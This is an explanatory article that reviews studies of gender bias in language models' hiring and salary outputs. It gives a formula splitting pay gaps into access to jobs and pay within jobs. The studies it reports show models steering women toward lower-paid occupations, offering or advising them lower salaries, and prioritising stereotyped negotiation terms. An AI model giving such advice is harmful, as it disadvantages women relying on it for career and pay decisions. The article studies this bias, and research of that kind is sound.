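Most of the models tested recommend slightly lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. It is less clear whether models also steer women towards worse-paid jobs. Five of six models did so in a test with more than 300,000 job advertisements, but in other tests models preferred women for most jobs, including some well-paid ones.

### Which job, and how much for it

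Women can earn less than men on average because they get fewer of the well-paid jobs or because they earn less in the same job. The 2019 test of BERT measured neither cause, because it only compared "he" with "she" beside job titles and used salary to choose the titles, as a proxy for prestige.

Suppose a model assigns people to jobs and recommends their salaries. Let $m_j$ be the share of the men who get job *j* and $f_j$ the share of the women, and let $M_j$ and $F_j$ be the salaries of men and women in that job. The gap between men's and women's average pay is then:

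$$\text{pay gap} = \sum_j (m_j - f_j)\,M_j + \sum_j f_j\,(M_j - F_j)$$

The first sum is the part of the gap due to access to jobs, and the second is the part due to unequal pay within jobs. The table applies the formula to three invented models that hire people as either engineers or receptionists. All three pay male engineers $120,000 and male receptionists $40,000.

| Model | Men who become engineers | Women who become engineers | Women's pay in the same job | Gap from access | Gap within jobs | Total gap |
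|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Equal | $32,000 | $0 | $32,000 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 2% less | $0 | $1,760 | $1,760 |
| C | 50% | 70% | 2% less | −$16,000 | $1,920 | −$14,080 |

Comparing salaries only within each job would show no bias in model A, even though it has by far the largest overall pay gap against women. Model C offers women less than men in both jobs, but women still earn more on average because more of them are engineers.

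### Mr. X or Ms. X

For *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) collected 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. They gave each job title and description to six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. About 36% of the advertisements stated a salary range, so they could compare pay in the jobs where a model chose the woman with pay in the jobs where it chose the man.

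They give the differences in log points:

$$\text{log points} = 100 \times \ln\frac{\text{typical pay where the model chose the woman}}{\text{typical pay where it chose the man}}$$

Log points are almost the same as percentages for small gaps. A gap of −9 log points means the women's jobs paid 8.6% less. The two differ more for large gaps, and −84 log points means the women's jobs paid 57% less.

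The models chose women at very different rates, which makes their pay gaps hard to compare. Ministral chose Ms. X for only 1.39% of the advertisements, mostly ones that explicitly asked for a woman. Those jobs paid more on average than the rest, but they were a small and unusual group. The researchers therefore equalised the callbacks by taking the probability that a model gave to "Ms." for each advertisement and moving the cutoff until women got half of the interviews.

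| Model | Callbacks for women | Callbacks for women, names in reverse order | Pay gap, model's own choices (log points) | Pay gap, equal callbacks (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | −22.7 | −65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | +13.8 | +15 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | −16.0 | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | −4.1 | −9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | None | −14 |
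| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | +19.9 | −84 |

When the cutoff was moved so that women and men received equal callbacks, five of the six models chose women for jobs that paid 9% to 57% less than the jobs they chose men for. Llama 3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more. The advertisements include both low-paid and high-paid jobs, which allows a comparison that the 2019 test lacked. Moving the cutoff also removes most of a model's general preference for one gender.

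Swapping the order of the two names raised Ministral's callback rate for women from 1.39% to 99.86%. The model almost always chose the candidate in the same position, so the 1.39% is not evidence of a preference for men. Only three of the six models favoured men in the original order and only two in the reverse order, although according to the abstract most of them tend to favour men.

Ministral's gap of 84 log points may still be valid despite the swap. If the position of a name shifted the odds by the same factor in every advertisement, the advertisements would keep their order from most to least "female", and the gap with equal callbacks would stay the same. But if position almost entirely determines the answer, the remaining differences between advertisements may be tiny and depend on something irrelevant, such as length. Asking about each job with the names in both orders and averaging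 the log odds would be safer. Llama 3.1's smaller gap is more trustworthy because the model's callback rate hardly changed.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined the source of Llama 3.1's pay gap. Among advertisements with enough information, the jobs for which it chose women paid 3 log points less than those for which it chose men. When they compared only jobs in the same occupation and the same Indian state, the gap reversed and slightly favoured women. It disappeared once they also accounted for education, experience and whether the job was full-time. Llama 3.1 therefore chose women for lower-paying occupations, but within an occupation it did not favour men for the better-paid jobs.

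Sorting women and men into different occupations doesn't always lower women's pay. The researchers measured this sorting with the dissimilarity index, the share of women who would have to change occupation to match the distribution of men. With equal callbacks for women and men, the index was 25% for Llama 3.1 and 32% for Llama 3. Llama 3, the older model, separated women and men more but chose women for better-paid occupations than Llama 3.1 did.

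The results also depend on the rest of the prompt. With the plain prompt and equal callbacks for women and men, Llama 3.1 showed a pay penalty for women of about 9%. When the researchers told the model to answer as a person low in openness, the penalty rose to 89%. For a person low in conscientiousness, it became a premium of 1.8%.

### Skills and words in the advertisements

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also examined which skills and words in an advertisement made Llama 3.1 more likely to choose the woman.

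| | Towards women | Towards men |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Career counselling, writing, recruitment, Microsoft Office | Web development, computer hardware, banking, accounting, cooking |
| Character | Empathy, sincerity, honesty | Aggression, vigilance |
| Working with people | Motivating, mentoring | Managing, supervising |
| Conditions | Remote work, flexible schedules | Travel, night shifts |

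Career counselling raised the probability of choosing the woman by 7.6 percentage points, the largest effect of any reported skill. Microsoft Office raised it by 1.9 points, while the skills in the men's column lowered it by 1.6 to 4.5 points. A single list of technology skills, like the one in the 2019 test, would combine office programs associated with women and programming tools associated with men.

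The advertisements also suggest a direct link between men and money. When the share of words about money rose by one standard deviation, the probability of choosing the woman fell by 1.3 points. Words about power lowered it by 0.6 points, and words about helping others raised it by 0.7. The effects are small, but they match the usual stereotype that associates men with agency and women with communion.

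It is harder to call the whole pattern a stereotype. The researchers compared the model's word scores with the words that employers used when they asked for women or men on another Indian job site. The correlation was only 0.095, and it was 0.158 with words that attracted a larger share of female applicants. Some of the individual scores are probably noise. For example, programmers use both Flume and Sqoop to move large amounts of data, but Flume leaned female and Sqoop leaned male. The researchers still take this as a sign that the model associates men with big data.

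### Invented workers with equal salaries

A model can also generate both a worker's gender and salary. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to write profiles of American workers, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. The models produced over 1.5 million profiles across 41 occupations. The researchers compared these profiles with official statistics for 2023.

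The models ranked the occupations by salary in much the same order as the official figures, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80. The amounts were less accurate, especially for the highest-paid jobs. Gemini's typical salary for a chief executive was about 15 times the official median.

The models showed almost no pay gap between women and men within occupations. In the official data, the median gap across occupations was $7,592 in favor of men, compared with $0 in three of the models and $750 in Gemini. Male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones in the official data, but three of the models gave both the same salary. The researchers conclude that salary in the models depends largely on the job.

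This result covers only those of the 41 occupations that met two conditions. Official statistics had to give separate earnings for women and men, which they do for 25, and the model had to produce workers of both genders, which it often did not. In a typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek or Mistral had the same gender, as did at least 99% of GPT-4's. The comparison therefore used 11 to 24 occupations per model and left out those for which a model produced only one gender. A median of $0 can also hide gaps in individual occupations.

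Women and men can have equal pay within each occupation and still differ in average pay overall. The models gave women a larger share of some high-status professions than they have in the real workforce. Women made up 85% of Gemini's software developers, compared with 20% in the official data, and 78% of its engineers, compared with 15%. Men dominated truck driving, construction and electrical work even more than they do in reality. If women's larger share of well-paid professions outweighed the differences in other occupations, the women in the profiles could have a higher average salary than the men. Testing this would require comparing the pay of all the women with that of all the men, across occupations.

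### Hired more often, offered less

Studies of simulated hiring keep the job the same and change only the candidate's name or pronouns. An early example is *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* by Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), which tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B with 320 first names that suggest a gender and race.

In the hiring test, each model chose one of eight names for a job. Official figures on workers' gender covered 30 of the occupations, and women were the majority in half of them. GPT-3.5 chose mostly female names for 23 of the 30, and Llama 3 for 22.

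In the salary test, each prompt described a single candidate who had passed an initial screening. When the prompt gave only a name and an occupation, Llama 3 offered men and women significantly different salaries in 12 of 28 occupations, and offered women less in 11 of them. GPT-3.5's offers differed significantly in four occupations, and it offered women more in three of them.

Nghiem and colleagues then added biographies to the prompts, after removing signs of gender from them. Women got lower offers in nearly all the occupations with a significant gap, but the gaps were small, at most 1.8%. Llama 3's average gap fell from 3.75% to 1.17%, although the two averages cover different occupations. The names probably affected the offers less because the models had more information about each candidate. More gaps were significant because each occupation had 20 biographies, and so 20 times as many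 prompts.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with real résumés. Their paper is recent, but the seven models date from 2023 and early 2024: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 120 résumés from 24 fields, with either typically male and female names or neutral names followed by pronouns. They asked three questions in separate prompts:

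1. How qualified is this candidate, from 1 to 10?
2. Do you hire this candidate?
3. What total annual pay do you offer?

Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. Gerszberg and colleagues call this a double standard.

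The pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar across all fields. The largest gap among more than a thousand combinations of model, prompt, type of name and field was 11 cents, when Mistral set the pay of consultants. This extreme is not a reliable guide to the typical gap, especially as each field had only five résumés. The prompt that produced it told the model to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither this instruction nor a request for reasons reliably reduced the bias.

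The paper compares these gaps with the American average, where women earn 84 cents for every dollar men earn. But the national figure includes women and men in different jobs, while the résumé test only compares offers for the same job. A model with a 3-cent gap within a job could produce a much larger or smaller gap overall, depending on which jobs it selects women and men for.

### What salary to ask for

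Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked each of four versions of ChatGPT 98,800 questions about what salary to propose in a negotiation, a figure that depends on tactics as well as the market rate. They varied the new employee's pronouns, university and degree subject, and whether the employee or the employer was asking.

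Gender made a statistically significant difference in all four versions of ChatGPT, but the largest gaps were between versions and between advice to employees and advice to employers. With so many prompts, even a small gender gap can be statistically significant.

There is no correct answer to compare this kind of advice with. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, the researchers note that women often negotiate less aggressively because people discriminate against them when they push hard. Advising one woman to open with a lower figure could therefore be cautious, but if every woman followed that advice, the pay gap would continue.

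Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested salary advice from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. In each prompt, the user gave one fact about themselves, such as being female, Hispanic or a refugee, and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The prompts covered five fields, including law and medicine, and the researchers repeated each one 30 times.

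The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men. Of 400 comparisons between pairs of users, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% level. Only 40 of the comparisons were between women and men, and the others concerned ethnicity or migration, so the 27.8% does not measure the effect of gender alone.

The same models' accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely depended on whether the researchers told them they were male or female. When the models graded a user's answers, every significant difference favoured women, even for wrong answers. A model can therefore grade women more leniently and still advise them to ask for less money.

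Newer models still give different salary advice to women and men. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four models with 80,000 prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The candidates had the same qualifications and differed only in their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap averaged $5,820 but varied widely between models, with $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude.

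The models also gave men and women different priorities. Born and colleagues had each model rank 25 terms to negotiate. The odds of a higher priority were 2.32 times as high for women as for men for remote or hybrid work, and 2.26 times as high for parental leave. They were lower for women for company shares or share options (0.61 times the odds for men) and salary increases (0.75 times). The prompts included no information about children or what the candidate wanted.

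To check whether these differences matched a stereotype, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more people linked a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women (a correlation of −0.71). This is better evidence of a stereotype than the models' scores alone, because it compares those scores with what people associate with the two roles.

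Born and colleagues argue that even if the models are predicting real preferences, since women may value flexible work more on average, they still apply a group average to a person who has expressed no such preference. They also point out that a user can't see what the model would have told someone of the other gender. Their study did not test whether people follow the advice, and all the names it used were typical of White Americans.

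The dollar amounts may soon be out of date, because companies keep changing their models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models on startup investments in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. Only one of the models was still available in the same way. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but about four fifths as strongly as before. If salary advice changes similarly, the direction of the gap Born's team found will be a better guide to later models than the dollar figures.

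### Why the answers differ

A slight preference for men may change a salary offer by only 1% or 2%, because the job largely determines the salary. The same preference can decide a choice between two candidates. Suppose a model gives Ms. X a probability of 51% for every badly paid job and 49% for every well-paid one. If it always gives the more probable answer, it will choose women for all the badly paid jobs and men for all the well-paid ones. A pay gap in log points can therefore be very large even if the model's preference is weak, much as the male-leaning share counts an entry in full even if its score is tiny.

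Training could also affect hiring and salary answers differently. Developers may train models to avoid obvious discrimination in hiring, and Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that the preference for women is an overcorrection. A slightly lower salary is harder to notice because it shows only when someone compares many answers. This would explain why models hire more women but offer them lower salaries, although none of these studies tested it.

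Pronoun tests measure something different from salary advice and hiring decisions. A model might strongly associate "he" with "finance director" and still recommend the same salary for a man and a woman in that post. It might also choose the woman when both apply, because a hiring prompt calls for a judgment about who should get the job, not who usually has it. Conversely, a model with no preference between "he" and "she" for any job title could still advise every woman to ask for $5,000 less than a man.

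To compare the three kinds of result directly, researchers would need to test the same model on the same occupations. They could measure its pronoun scores, have it choose between equally qualified candidates presented in both orders, and ask what it would pay each of them. They could then use the choices and salaries to calculate both parts of the pay gap in the formula, and check whether the pronoun scores predict either part.
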